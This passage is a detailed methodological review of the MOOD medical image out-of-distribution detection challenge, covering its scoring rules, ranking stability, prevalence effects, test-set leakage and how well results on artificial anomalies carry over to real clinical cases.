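The organisers had planned to run MOOD once and then keep a permanent leaderboard, but they turned it into an annual challenge. The 2022 plan, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2022* (Zimmerer, Petersen and colleagues, 2022), describes the changes made in 2021. In 2020, every method had missed some obvious anomalies, though not the same ones, and performance on medically relevant categories was poor. For 2021, the organisers added new synthetic anomalies and gave more weight to clinically relevant types and to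 those that earlier methods had missed. Detection of medical conditions improved, and the teams' results became more alike, but the organisers still judged overall performance "far from medical relevancy".

The organizers kept the same categories in 2022 and renewed some of the synthetic cases. Participation stayed roughly constant, with about 70 registrations and ten entries a year.

Replacing the anomalies keeps teams from learning the test, but it also makes scores from different years hard to compare. If AP on medical conditions rises after the organisers have changed the mixture, the methods may have improved or the new cases may be easier. To distinguish between these explanations, the organisers could easily run an earlier winning method on the new test set, since they have the method's container.

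The largest change was to the pixel-level task, where the organisers replaced AP in 2023 with a measure that counts anomalies instead of pixels. They explain in the 2024 plan that AP gives too much weight to large anomalies. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 10,000 pixels and four of 100 pixels each. Software that finds only the large one has found 96% of the abnormal pixels but missed four of the five lesions.

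The new measure works as follows:

1. The software marks each pixel as normal or abnormal. If it gives continuous scores instead, the organisers choose the threshold that works best on a set of toy cases.
2. Each group of connected abnormal pixels becomes one predicted object. The organisers discard objects less than half the size of the smallest anomaly in the test set or more than twice the size of the largest.
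3. A predicted object matches a real anomaly if its centre of mass lies within the anomaly's outline, with any hollows filled in, and its size is between half and twice that of the anomaly.
4. Matched anomalies count as true positives (TP), unmatched anomalies as false negatives (FN) and unmatched predictions as false positives (FP). The score, called F1, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), calculated over the whole dataset.

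In the example, the software has one true positive and four false negatives, so its F1 is 2 / (2 + 0 + 4), or 0.33. The organisers chose this way of matching because it resembles the practical task of showing a physician something to examine, and a radiologist told them it was reasonable.

Some scoring rules favour the software or penalise it oddly. The organisers can discard small false alarms more accurately than a hospital could, because no hospital knows the size of the smallest anomaly it will meet. A prediction in exactly the right place but 2.5 times too large counts as both a missed anomaly and a false alarm, although it would lead a physician straight to the lesion. The 2024 plan's rule for failures also looks mistaken, because a scan that the software fails to process adds nothing to any of the three counts. A program that crashed on a scan with five lesions would lose nothing,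 while one that ran and missed all five would have five false negatives.

In the same plan, the organisers report that the more clinical focus had improved performance on medical conditions. They still judged that the methods needed significant improvement to be clinically relevant, much as they had four years earlier.

Web searches up to October 2026 found no plan or results for a 2025 or 2026 edition. They also found no full set of scores for 2021 to 2024, though the organisers have posted some results on the challenge's website. The 2020 figures are therefore the most recent detailed ones, and detectors have changed a good deal since then.

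### Criticisms of the design

MOOD covers only brain MRI and abdominal CT, and it includes no children. The organisers write in the 2024 plan that they want to evaluate methods that could work on any part of the body, but that the available data limited them to two regions. Suitable data is scarce partly because a collection needs hundreds of normal scans from a consistent source and a licence that lets the organisers distribute altered copies. Both MOOD collections meet these requirements. Success on both regions is some evidence that a method is general, but a hospital with another kind of scan would need its own test.

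The range of normal cases is also narrow. In the 2024 plan, the organisers list changes of protocol and patient population among the things a detector should notice, but they also say that they draw the test cases from the same distribution as the training data and then introduce anomalies. MOOD therefore probably reveals little about how a detector responds to a new scanner or a different group of patients.

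MOOD's organisers justify the challenge partly by the danger that other medical software will fail on unfamiliar scans, but the challenge includes no such software. A detector gets the same credit for flagging a harmless deformation as for flagging one that would cause a wrong diagnosis. In *OpenMIBOOD*, by contrast, Gutbrod and colleagues start each benchmark with a trained classifier.

The omission makes sense for the organisers' stated aim of helping physicians notice unexpected findings, because that use involves no second model. But destroyed scans and shuffled pixels are odd test cases for that aim, since a radiologist would see most of them at once. MOOD combines anomalies that matter for two different jobs into one score, so a reader who cares about only one job needs the results by category. The organisers could add the missing part without changing the scans by running a fixed model,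 such as one that outlines the liver, on every abdominal test case and recording where its output becomes wrong.

The published documents do not include the number of natural anomalies in the test, the diseases they show, or the medical training of the people who labelled them. It is also unclear from them whether several test cases come from one person's scan. If so, the test contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The pictures in the 2020 report may not represent the test cases, because the organisers made some of them only as illustrations.

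The organisers withhold this information because they think any of it could help a team cheat, in the current edition or a later one. However, two independent reviewers and a third person who assessed their reviews examined the 2020 design before the challenge began. The organisers were also willing to show the hidden details to reviewers who agreed not to compete.

Reviewers can judge a plan, but other researchers still cannot check a label or repeat the evaluation. A challenge could reduce this problem by publishing each test set once a new one has replaced it, as the organisers of the de-identification challenge MIDI-B did after their final test. This would be difficult for MOOD, because the new test would need new types of anomaly as well as new cases, and the supply of normal scans is limited. An easier option would be to publish the number of cases in each category and a small random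 sample of each.

### An organiser's decisions, in order

1. **Purpose.** Decide whether the detector should protect a model or help a person find disease. If it should protect a model, choose that model now and measure how much each type of anomaly harms it.
2. **Scans.** Find at least two collections that differ in organ and in how much normal cases vary. Check that their licences allow altered copies, and use each collection for both its normal and its abnormal test cases.
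3. **Natural anomalies.** Remove these before choosing the training scans. Have two qualified people label them independently, and record their disagreements.
4. **Synthetic anomalies.** List the types that users are likely to meet, then fix the number of cases for each. Avoid making several cases from one person's scan, or report how many there are.
5. **Secrecy.** Write down what teams may know, what only reviewers may know and when the rest will become public. Test the preprocessing by trying to match processed scans to the public originals.
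6. **Scoring.** Publish the measure, the ranking rule and the scoring code before the first entry. Run the code on imaginary entries that crash, flag everything or flag nothing, and correct any rule that rewards them.
7. **Eligibility.** Exclude the organisers' own institutes, as MOOD does. State whether teams may use other data or pretrained networks, and require winners to publish their code.
8. **Submission.** Run containers without internet access. Provide toy cases that test the packaging, and set the time limit after calculating how long all the permitted entries would take.
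9. **Feedback.** Return only toy-case scores during the challenge, or use a validation set whose anomalies differ in kind from those in the final test. Limit the number of entries more strictly if teams see any score that depends on hidden cases.
10. **Reporting.** Give results for each category and for natural anomalies alone, along with the false alarms at a useful detection rate. Include a simple baseline, such as a detector that uses only average brightness.
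11. **The next edition.** Replace the anomalies that teams have probably learned to expect. Keep some hidden cases unchanged and rerun the previous winner, so that a higher score can count as progress.

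## Reading challenge scores and rankings

A leaderboard shows how each detector performed on one set of test cases, by one measure. A hospital considering a detector wants to know how many scans its staff would have to read and how many abnormal ones they would miss. Both numbers depend heavily on prevalence, the share of out-of-distribution cases, which is usually much higher in a test set than in practice.

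### The same detector at two prevalences

Suppose a detector catches 90% of abnormal scans and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. In a test set of 500 abnormal and 500 normal scans, it flags 450 abnormal and 50 normal ones, so its precision is 90%. At a hospital where 1 scan in 100 is abnormal, 1,000 scans include 10 abnormal ones. The detector flags 9 of those and 99 of the 990 normal scans, and its precision is 9/108, or about 8%. In general,

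precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)),

where R is recall, F is the false positive rate and π is the prevalence. At the 1 fraud in 580 payments of the Worldline dataset, the same detector's precision would be about 1.5%.

AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on the prevalence of OOD scans, but average precision (AP) does. In the earlier invented example of ten brain scans, AP was 0.89. If each of the six healthy scans were replaced by 66 scans with the same score, 4 of 400 scans would be OOD. AUROC would stay at 0.875 and FPR@95 at 50%, but AP would fall to 0.75. The drop is modest only because three OOD scans score higher than every healthy one. If healthy scan D had the highest score instead, AP would be 0.62 with 10 scans and 0.03 with 400.

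Zimmerer and colleagues chose AP for MOOD partly because they consider it more robust than AUROC when one class is much larger than the other. When anomalies are rare, false alarms that barely change AUROC can lower AP substantially. But anomalies are not rare in MOOD's test set, so a high AP there does not show that most of a hospital's flags would be correct.

### What guessing would score

A detector that assigns scores at random flags normal and abnormal scans at the same rate. Its precision, the share of flagged scans that are abnormal, is therefore about π, the share of abnormal scans in the test set, at any threshold. Average precision (AP) is an average of these precisions, so it is also about π, as *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) shows.

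In a finite test set, random guessing gives an average AP slightly above π, though any single random ranking may score higher or lower. The table applies the formulas in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) to a complete list of 688 cases, the size of MOOD's sample-level brain test. The ranges are approximate and cover 95% of random rankings.

| Share of abnormal cases | Average AP from guessing | Usual range |
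|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.71 |

The organisers kept the share of abnormal cases secret, which matters most for interpreting the last-placed brain entry of 2020, with its AP of 0.634. That score is far above the range expected from guessing if half the cases were abnormal, but at the bottom of the range if two thirds were. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* does not specify whether its range of one half to two thirds refers to normal or abnormal cases. If it refers to normal cases, the abnormal share is between one third and one half, and 0.634 would be far above guessing throughout that range. The winner's 0.962 is well above chance in every case.

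The uncertainty is worse for pixel-level scores. Two abdominal entries had a pixel-level AP of 0.014, which could be several times the chance level or no better than chance, depending on how much of each scan the anomalies fill.

Organisers who want to keep the share of anomalous scans (π) secret can publish AUROC alongside AP, since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. They can also report results on a separate balanced test, as Zimmerer and colleagues did when they compared categories of anomaly, where chance was about 0.50. Publishing the AP of a detector that gives every scan the same score would reveal the share, because that AP is exactly π.

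### How many scans are left to read

A reader can turn FPR@95, written F below, into a workload. The share of all scans that the detector flags is

0.95π + F(1 − π).

The table gives this share for three prevalences and two values of FPR@95, along with the share of flagged scans that are abnormal.

| Prevalence | FPR@95 = 5%: scans to read | Of those, abnormal | FPR@95 = 50%: scans to read | Of those, abnormal |
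|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 73% | 66% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% | 55% | 17% |
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 50% | 1.9% |

A detector with an FPR@95 of 50% saves about a quarter of the reading in a balanced test and about half when 1% of scans are abnormal. In the second case, out of 10,000 scans, the physician would read 5,045 to find 95 abnormal ones, or about 53 scans for each, and the detector would miss five. A physician who knows that about 98 in 100 flags are false may start to dismiss them too quickly.

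At the same prevalence, an FPR@95 of 5% leaves 590 scans to read. Cutting false alarms therefore matters much more at a hospital than in a balanced test, where the same improvement only reduces the share of scans to read from 73% to 50%.

Zimmerer and colleagues leave open whether a clinic would need a detector to catch more than 95% of anomalous scans, although the physicians they consulted were interested in the measure. The missed 5% are also unlikely to be a random selection. If the test mixes easy and hard anomalies, a detector can reach 95% overall while missing most cases of one uncommon type.

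### Why the best abdominal score came fourth

On MOOD's sample-level abdominal test in 2020, four teams had an AP between 0.871 and 0.876. NUDT had the highest AP of the four, 0.876, but finished fourth overall, behind the other three.

In a consensus ranking like MOOD's, the order closest to the separate rankings depends on how one measures the difference, as Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) explain in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. If the measure is the sum of squared differences in rank, the consensus order is simply the order of the teams' average ranks. Average ranks reproduce MOOD's published order:

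| Team | Brain rank | Abdomen rank | Sum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Naval Marimont | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Canon Medical | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| NUDT | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Tuluptceva | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| A1 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Saase | 6 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| A2 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 |

NUDT won on the abdomen but came seventh on the brain, which hurt its overall ranking more than the win helped. Ranks don't reflect margins, so FPI's lead of 0.089 over the next team on the brain and NUDT's lead of 0.002 on the abdomen each count as one place. Wiesenfarth and colleagues also point out that each test contributes equally to the consensus ranking, however unstable its own ranking is, unless the organisers assign weights.

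Small changes to the ranking method alter the order of the teams. If the organisers had treated the four abdominal leaders as tied, each would have had a rank of 2.5. NUDT's sum would have been 9.5, and Tuluptceva would have overtaken it with 9. Averaging the AP values instead of the ranks also puts Tuluptceva fourth (0.851) and NUDT fifth (0.834). FPI wins under all three methods.

Pixel-level scores are averages over batches of 20 scans, which hides differences in the general level of scores from one scan to another. Those differences would matter to a hospital using one threshold for everybody. Suppose one batch contains an abnormal pixel with a score of 0.9 and a normal one with 0.8, and another contains an abnormal pixel with 0.5 and a normal one with 0.4. Each batch has an AP of 1, so the average is 1. If all four pixels are ranked together, the normal pixel with 0.8 ranks above the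 abnormal one with 0.5, and AP is 0.83. The organisers used the same batches for every team and checked the results with another random division, so the comparison between teams was fair, but the scores are not comparable with an AP calculated over a whole test set.

### Would the same team win again?

A different sample of patients would have produced slightly different scores. Bootstrapping estimates how different, using only the existing test cases. For the abdominal test it would work like this:

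1. Draw 599 cases at random from the 599 test cases, returning each to the pool before drawing the next. Some cases appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Calculate every team's AP on this sample and rank the teams.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times or more.
4. Count how often each team took each place.

If NUDT came first in 35% of the samples and three other teams shared most of the rest, the organisers should declare a four-way tie. For OOD tests, each sample should keep the numbers of normal and abnormal cases fixed, or AP will vary with prevalence as well as with the detector. If several test cases come from one person's scan, the organisers should draw people instead of cases, since altered copies of the same scan are not independent.

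Wiesenfarth and colleagues showed why a ranking's stability needs checking, using two simulated challenges, each with five algorithms and 50 test cases. In the first, each algorithm's scores fell in a separate range, with no overlap. In the second, all scores came from a single distribution, so the algorithms were equally good. Both challenges produced the same ranking from first to fifth. Bootstrapping distinguished them, because the order never changed across resamples in the first challenge but changed constantly in the second.

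MOOD's 2020 report contains no confidence intervals or bootstrapped ranks. The 2024 plan includes bootstrapping with software released by Wiesenfarth's team. Until those results are available, readers can make a rough estimate of the uncertainty from other medical tasks. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) took 19 trained models on each of 12 medical classification tasks and fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs. They treated that distribution as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and checked how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true score. A 95% interval with a total width of 0.1 typically required about 250 cases. For AUROC, even 1,000 cases did not narrow the interval to 0.05.

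The interval around a score narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so 599 cases would typically give about ±0.03. The gap of 0.005 between the four abdominal leaders is far smaller. But their scores are not independent, because every team was tested on the same scans and probably failed on many of the same ones. Even if the errors in two teams' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the difference between the scores would be about ±0.015, three times the gap. FPI's lead on the brain scans is large enough to be convincing.

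André and colleagues recommend the percentile bootstrap as the most reliable general method. It recalculates the score on thousands of resampled test sets and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, usually in a few seconds. However, when they averaged AP over several classes with equal weight, percentile intervals needed unusually many test cases to contain the true score as often as they should. With 50 test cases, every serious failure of the percentile intervals for accuracy came from an imbalanced dataset. An interval from a test with only a handful of natural anomalies may therefore be too narrow, and a simulation like theirs is a sensible way to check.

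### Evidence from other medical challenges

Researchers have known since at least 2018 that rankings are fragile. In *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues examined 150 biomedical image challenges held up to the end of 2016. They reanalysed the 2015 segmentation contests, in which software outlines an organ or lesion, and changed one decision at a time.

Changing the measure could greatly change an algorithm's rank. One common measure is the greatest distance between the predicted outline and the true one, and a variant ignores the largest 5% of distances. In one task, the algorithm that came last of ten on the original measure came first on the variant. Using a different expert's outlines or combining the scores from individual cases differently also changed rankings.

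The choice of test cases affected the rankings just as much. When the researchers bootstrapped the cases, the winner's position was stable in only 21% of tasks with the most popular overlap measure, and in 11% and 9% with the two distance measures. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could have won if the organisers had left out a single case. Some challenges also ignored missing results, which rewarded teams for withholding bad ones. A quarter of the 419 losing entries would have come first if their teams had submitted only the most plausible outlines.

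These figures probably overstate the problem for MOOD, whose tests contain hundreds of cases, compared with 20 for the median task in the 2018 study. But segmentation yields a detailed score for every case, while sample-level OOD detection yields only one number to compare with one label. André and colleagues found that classification needs about five times as many cases as segmentation for an interval of the same width.

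Ordinary research papers have the same weakness. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference and found only one that reported confidence intervals. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) added 126 classification papers from the same conference and estimated how likely each claim of superiority was to be false. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58%. The median improvement in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images. Supporting a gain that small would take at least eight times as many images.

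The estimate depends on how often two models are right about the same cases. Suppose model A classifies 455 of 500 images correctly and model B 450. If they disagree on only five images and A is correct on all five, the chance that B is at least as good as A is about 2%, assuming no prior reason to favour either. If they disagree on 45, with A correct on 25 and B on 20, that chance is about 23%. Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the papers' raw results, so they took typical levels of agreement from other datasets. Their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower levels, but their figure for any single paper is uncertain. MOOD's organisers have every team's scores on every case and could do the calculation exactly.

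### How a hidden test set leaks

A team that sees its score after every entry can learn about the test set without seeing any scans. The simplest way is to submit many versions of a program and keep the one that scores highest. If a team submitted ten equally good versions to a test with 599 cases, and their errors were independent, the highest score would typically be about 0.025 too high. With 100 versions, the excess would be about 0.04. Versions of one program share most of their errors, so the real excess would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.008 for ten versions and 0.013 for 100. Both amounts are larger than the gap between MOOD's four abdominal leaders.

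MOOD largely prevents this by returning only the scores on four toy cases. Those scores still carry some information. Zimmerer and colleagues made a larger set of similar cases, with artificial spheres and cubes, and used Kendall's tau to compare the teams' ranking on it with the final one. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of teams that two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

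For the sample-level task, tau was 0.36 on the brain and 0.64 on the abdomen. With eight teams there are 28 pairs, so the rankings agreed on about 19 pairs for the brain and 23 for the abdomen. Unrelated rankings would agree on at least 19 pairs about one time in seven, so the brain result is weak evidence. For the pixel-level task, tau was 0.50 on the brain and 1.00 on the abdomen. A team could therefore have used simple shapes to choose between methods for the abdominal task. Zimmerer and colleagues do not believe a detector tuned to such shapes would automatically do well on other anomalies.

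Repeated editions leak information more slowly. Each year's results show which methods scored well, and winning teams must publish their code. The next year's entrants can start from the best of the previous ten or so entries, so the same selection happens across many teams. Fields normally improve this way, but it becomes overfitting when the surviving methods suit the hidden cases better than new cases of the same kind.

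The size of the effect in medical challenges remains unclear. Maier-Hein and colleagues listed the right lifespan for a challenge as an open question, partly because of overfitting. Christodoulou and colleagues named repeated testing on the same cases as a major source of false claims, but did not measure its contribution. The 2022 MOOD winner did poorly on a rival team's CT scans, but those scans contained different kinds of shift, so the result does not show how large the effect is.

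Organisers could measure the effect by making a second hidden set with the same procedure and running old and new winners on both sets. If the 2020 winner, developed before anybody had received feedback, scores 0.05 lower on the new set, the new cases are probably harder by about that much. If the latest winner scores 0.12 lower, the additional 0.07 is an estimate of overfitting. Both differences need confidence intervals.

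### What a report must state

Maier-Hein and colleagues drew up a list of 53 details that describe a challenge. The typical task description included 64% of them. Only 18% of descriptions explained how missing results were handled, 15% stated which training data teams could use, and 5% described how uncertainty was handled. The table lists what a reader needs to interpret an OOD detection score.

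| Detail to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of ID and OOD cases, and of the people they come from | To work out the chance level of AP and the amount of independent evidence |
| AUROC, if the share of OOD cases must stay secret | To compare the result with a known chance level |
| The class that the 95% in FPR@95 refers to | To avoid comparing two different measures |
| Recall and false positive rate at a threshold chosen before the test | To calculate precision and reading load at the reader's own prevalence |
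| Results for each type of anomaly, with the number of cases, and for natural anomalies alone | To see whether easy cases account for the score |
| Whether the score covers the whole test set or averages over batches | To know which other scores it can be compared with |
| A 95% confidence interval, the method used and whether it resampled cases or people | To judge how much the score could change with other patients |
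| The rule for combining rankings, and how often each team kept its place in bootstrap samples | To tell a clear win from a tie |
| The treatment of cases that the software failed to process | To check that failures did not raise the score |
| The data and anomaly types used for training and tuning | To judge how unfamiliar the test anomalies were |
| The number of versions tested on these cases, the feedback after each, and any cases reused from earlier editions | To judge the risk of overfitting |

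## Whether results on artificial data hold for real cases

Most of the anomalies in MOOD are artificial, and Zimmerer and colleagues accept that results on them may not carry over directly to a clinic. They still prefer testing on a wide variety of alterations to testing on a few common diseases, because nobody knows in advance which anomalies a detector will encounter.

Results on artificial anomalies may not hold for real cases, because the anomalies may not resemble any seen in hospitals, and a detector may respond to traces of the editing instead of to abnormal anatomy.

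The best way to judge these objections is to run the same detectors on artificial and real cases. An evaluator can then check whether the detector that ranks first on artificial cases also ranks first on real ones, whether its score is similar on both, and whether a threshold chosen on artificial cases still works on real cases.

### Ranking detectors on spheres and cubes

The eight MOOD entries of 2020 ranked in a partly similar order on 100 scans with artificial spheres or cubes and on the full test. Unrelated rankings of eight teams would give a Kendall's tau of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the brain values of 0.36 and 0.50 are within two standard deviations of that average. The perfect agreement on the abdominal pixel-level task is much stronger evidence, since two random orders of eight teams match about once in 40,000. In all four comparisons, the same team won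 both tests and at least two of the top three teams were the same. The comparisons are not independent, because the same teams entered each one.

The agreement is interesting because the shapes looked very different from most of the anomalies in the full test. One team, Naval Marimont, had checked its method only on the three abnormal toy cases the organisers supplied, and it still came second in one task and third in the other. No entry detected the shapes perfectly, so Zimmerer and colleagues treat performance on them as an upper limit on what a detector can do in general. A developer could use a test like this to reject a weak detector with little effort.

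But most anomalies in the full test were synthetic too, so the correlation is between two artificial tests and provides no evidence about real disease.

### Simulated faults and clinical scans in radiotherapy

Some hospitals plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer from MRI alone. Software converts the MRI into an artificial CT scan, which the hospital uses to calculate the radiation dose. A metal hip implant can wipe out part of the MRI signal. In one example from Lund, in Sweden, clinically approved software filled the gap with soft tissue and left out the bone. (The manufacturer does not intend the software for patients with implants.)

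In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on normal pelvic scans from 384 patients, then tested it on artificial and real anomalies. The detector is meant to catch anomalous scans before they reach other software.

The artificial test set contained 242 copies of 49 normal scans, with noise, blur, ghosting, motion or interference spikes added. It excluded three other copies whose spikes were too faint to count. The detector's AUROC was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.99) on the artificial anomalies and 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) on 36 clinical ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal scans, it caught 91.0% of the artificial anomalies and a reported 90.9% of the clinical ones.

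The agreement is less impressive once one looks at the clinical cases.

| Clinical anomaly | Cases | How the scans differed from the training scans in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped field of view | 14 | Acquired differently |
| Metal hip implant | 8 | Four used another protocol |
| Gel spacer between prostate and rectum | 5 | Same dataset as the training scans |
| Device for internal radiotherapy | 4 | Acquired differently; female patients |
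| Unusual scans of one healthy volunteer | 5 | Two had another type of MRI contrast |

In 24 of the 36 cases, the hospital had acquired the scan differently from the training scans. Most of the anomalies were also large or affected the whole image, like the simulated faults. The detector missed all five gel spacers, which were the subtlest anomalies and otherwise the most similar to the training data. If it missed them at the 5% threshold, it could have caught at most 31 of the 36 anomalies, or 86%, so the published 90.9% is hard to explain.

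The study therefore supports only a narrow transfer from simulated to real faults. Performance on simulated faults that affect a whole image predicted how well the detector would handle other conspicuous problems on the same scanner. It did not predict the detector's difficulty with the spacers, because none of the simulations resembled one.

Kadhim and colleagues also trained a version for brain MRI and tested it on 255 real abnormal cases, including tumours, lesions and the after-effects of surgery. Its AUROC was 0.81. Real disease may be harder to detect than simulated faults, but this comparison cannot establish that. The brain scans came from several scanners, the detector calculated its score differently, and the researchers tested no artificial brain anomalies.

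Even 0.81 may be too optimistic. For each abnormality with a marked outline, the researchers gave the detector the slice in which that outline was largest, whereas a hospital would have to search the whole scan. The score also counts suspicious pixels, which makes small lesions harder to detect.

### Nineteen detectors on real lesions and inserted anomalies

Baugh, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation*, a paper on a new detector. They tested 19 detectors, including several versions of one model, on both real lesions and artificial anomalies.

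The real lesions came from 369 brain tumour patients and 655 stroke patients. The researchers tested the tumour patients' T2-weighted scans, where tumours look bright, separately from their T1-weighted scans, where tumours look fainter.

The artificial anomalies came from the Advancing Anomaly Detection Dataset (AADD), which uses MOOD's training scans. To address the objection about traces of editing, AADD alters the normal scans as well, so a detector cannot succeed merely by noticing that a scan was edited. In the brain scans, every normal case lacks detail of a certain size and is rotated by a moderate angle. Abnormal cases have the wrong angle or contain some of the missing detail. In the abdominal scans, every normal case contains a small artificial organ. In abnormal cases, this organ has an added texture, sits in the wrong place, consists of two pieces or is missing.

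The table gives the AUROC for deciding which slices contain an anomaly, for eight of the detectors and one deliberately crude rule.

| Method | Tumours, T2 | Tumours, T1 | Stroke | AADD brain | AADD abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-conditioned rectified flow | 0.915 | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.764 |
| Image-conditioned diffusion | 0.914 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.642 | 0.694 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.599 | 0.517 |
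| Feature autoencoder | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.762 | 0.612 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuned MAISI flow model | 0.773 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.431 | 0.508 |
| CutPaste | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.696 | 0.596 | 0.476 |
| Poisson image interpolation | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.691 | 0.519 | 0.484 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.598 | 0.646 | 0.558 | 0.511 | 0.448 |
| *Crude rule: more tissue means more abnormal* | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.818 | 0.522 | 0.409 |

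The researchers' own detector performed best, scoring between 0.87 and 0.92 on real lesions but only 0.74 on AADD's brain scans. In the radiotherapy study, the highest score was on artificial faults. An artificial test can therefore be easier or harder than a real one, and no fixed correction converts one score into the other.

Rankings carried over better. The AADD brain ranking predicted the order of detectors on real brain lesions better than chance, but less well than a ranking on another set of real lesions did. Kendall's tau between the AADD ranking and the real rankings, calculated from the published scores of all 19 detectors, is 0.52 for T2 tumours, 0.36 for T1 tumours and 0.35 for stroke. If the rankings were unrelated, tau would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The three real rankings agree more closely with one another, at 0.58, 0.68 and 0.73.

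Nearly all of that agreement comes from the four top-ranked detectors, which were the same on AADD's brain scans and on both versions of the tumour scans. Among the other 15 detectors, tau between AADD and the real datasets ranges from −0.04 to 0.23, which is no better than chance. A developer who relied on AADD would also have discarded the fine-tuned MAISI model, which came last on AADD's brain scans, worse than guessing, but fourth on the stroke data.

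AADD's ranking of detectors on abdominal data had almost no relation to their performance on brain lesions, with a tau between 0.02 and 0.17. This may be due to the change of organ or to the change from artificial to real anomalies. The study could not separate these explanations because it included no real abdominal disease.

### Real test sets have shortcuts too

The last row of the table shows why real lesions are not automatically a better test. The crude rule labels every pixel of tissue abnormal, so a slice with more brain in it gets a higher score. It uses no information about disease, yet it beat 16 of the 19 detectors on T2 tumours and 17 on the other two sets of real lesions. It did well because large slices from the middle of the head are more likely to include part of a lesion.

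On AADD's brain scans, the rule performed close to chance. Some of the agreement among the three real rankings may therefore reflect how strongly each detector responds to slice size. The rule is much less useful for locating a lesion. On T2 tumours, its pixel-level AP was 0.06, compared with 0.59 for the rectified flow detector.

The labels on real scans can also be incomplete. In the tumour dataset, experts outlined the tumour but not the healthy structures it had pushed out of shape. Baugh and colleagues show a case in which many of their models marked both a tumour and the deformed ventricle beside it. The models lost points for marking the ventricle, although a radiologist would probably agree that it looked abnormal.

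Similar problems appear when the real cases come from another dataset. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) built 13 tests around two models, one that outlines lung nodules on chest CT and one that outlines a tumour of the balance nerve on brain MRI. Seven tests used real scans from other datasets, and six used artificially altered ones.

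They included a method so simple that it should fail at most medical tasks. It works as follows:

1. Convert all scans to the same resolution and brightness range.
2. Count how many pixels of a scan fall into each narrow band of brightness.
3. Reduce these counts to a shorter list of numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Use the distance to the most similar training scan as the anomaly score.

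This histogram method ignores where each pixel is, so shuffling all the pixels in a scan would not change its score. The table compares it with MOOD-1, a reconstruction of the best MOOD entry of 2022, and with the feature method, which uses the internal features of the model that outlines nodules or tumours. The figures are the share of shifted scans that each detector wrongly accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution scans.

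| Scans | Shift | Type | MOOD-1 | Histogram | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Blur, noise or contrast change in one region | Artificial | 11% | 49% | 37% |
| Chest CT | Elastic deformation | Artificial | 16% | 15% | 37% |
| Chest CT | Head instead of chest | Real | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Chest CT | Liver instead of chest | Real | 56% | 51% | 13% |
| Chest CT | COVID-19 patients | Real | 51% | 54% | 75% |
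| Chest CT | Other scanners | Real | 73% | 88% | 89% |
| Brain MRI | Blur, noise or contrast change in one region | Artificial | 30% | 47% | 33% |
| Brain MRI | Interference spikes | Artificial | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| Brain MRI | Reduced resolution | Artificial | 57% | 9% | 20% |
| Brain MRI | Patient movement | Artificial | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| Brain MRI | Another type of brain tumour | Real | 10% | 0% | 0% |
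| Brain MRI | Healthy people | Real | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI | Other scanners | Real | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The histogram method made no errors on six tests, four of which used real scans. On average, it accepted 25% of shifted scans, compared with 31% for the best established method. An early version also came second in the 2022 MOOD challenge. These results give reason to doubt the tests, because a detector that flags every patient with another type of brain tumour may only be responding to differences in brightness between two datasets.

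Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend running simple methods like this before trusting a new benchmark. They acknowledge that their real datasets may differ from the training data in more ways than the labels describe. The scans of healthy people, for example, came from different machines and lacked the contrast agent used in the training scans.

The detectors easily caught some real shifts that did little harm but mostly missed one that did much more. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, and is 1 for a perfect match. On brain MRI from other scanners, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.89, and two of the detectors in the table flagged every scan. On chest CT from other scanners, it fell from 0.50 to 0.18, and even the best detector failed to flag 73% of the scans.

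### Detectors trained on anomalies like those in the test

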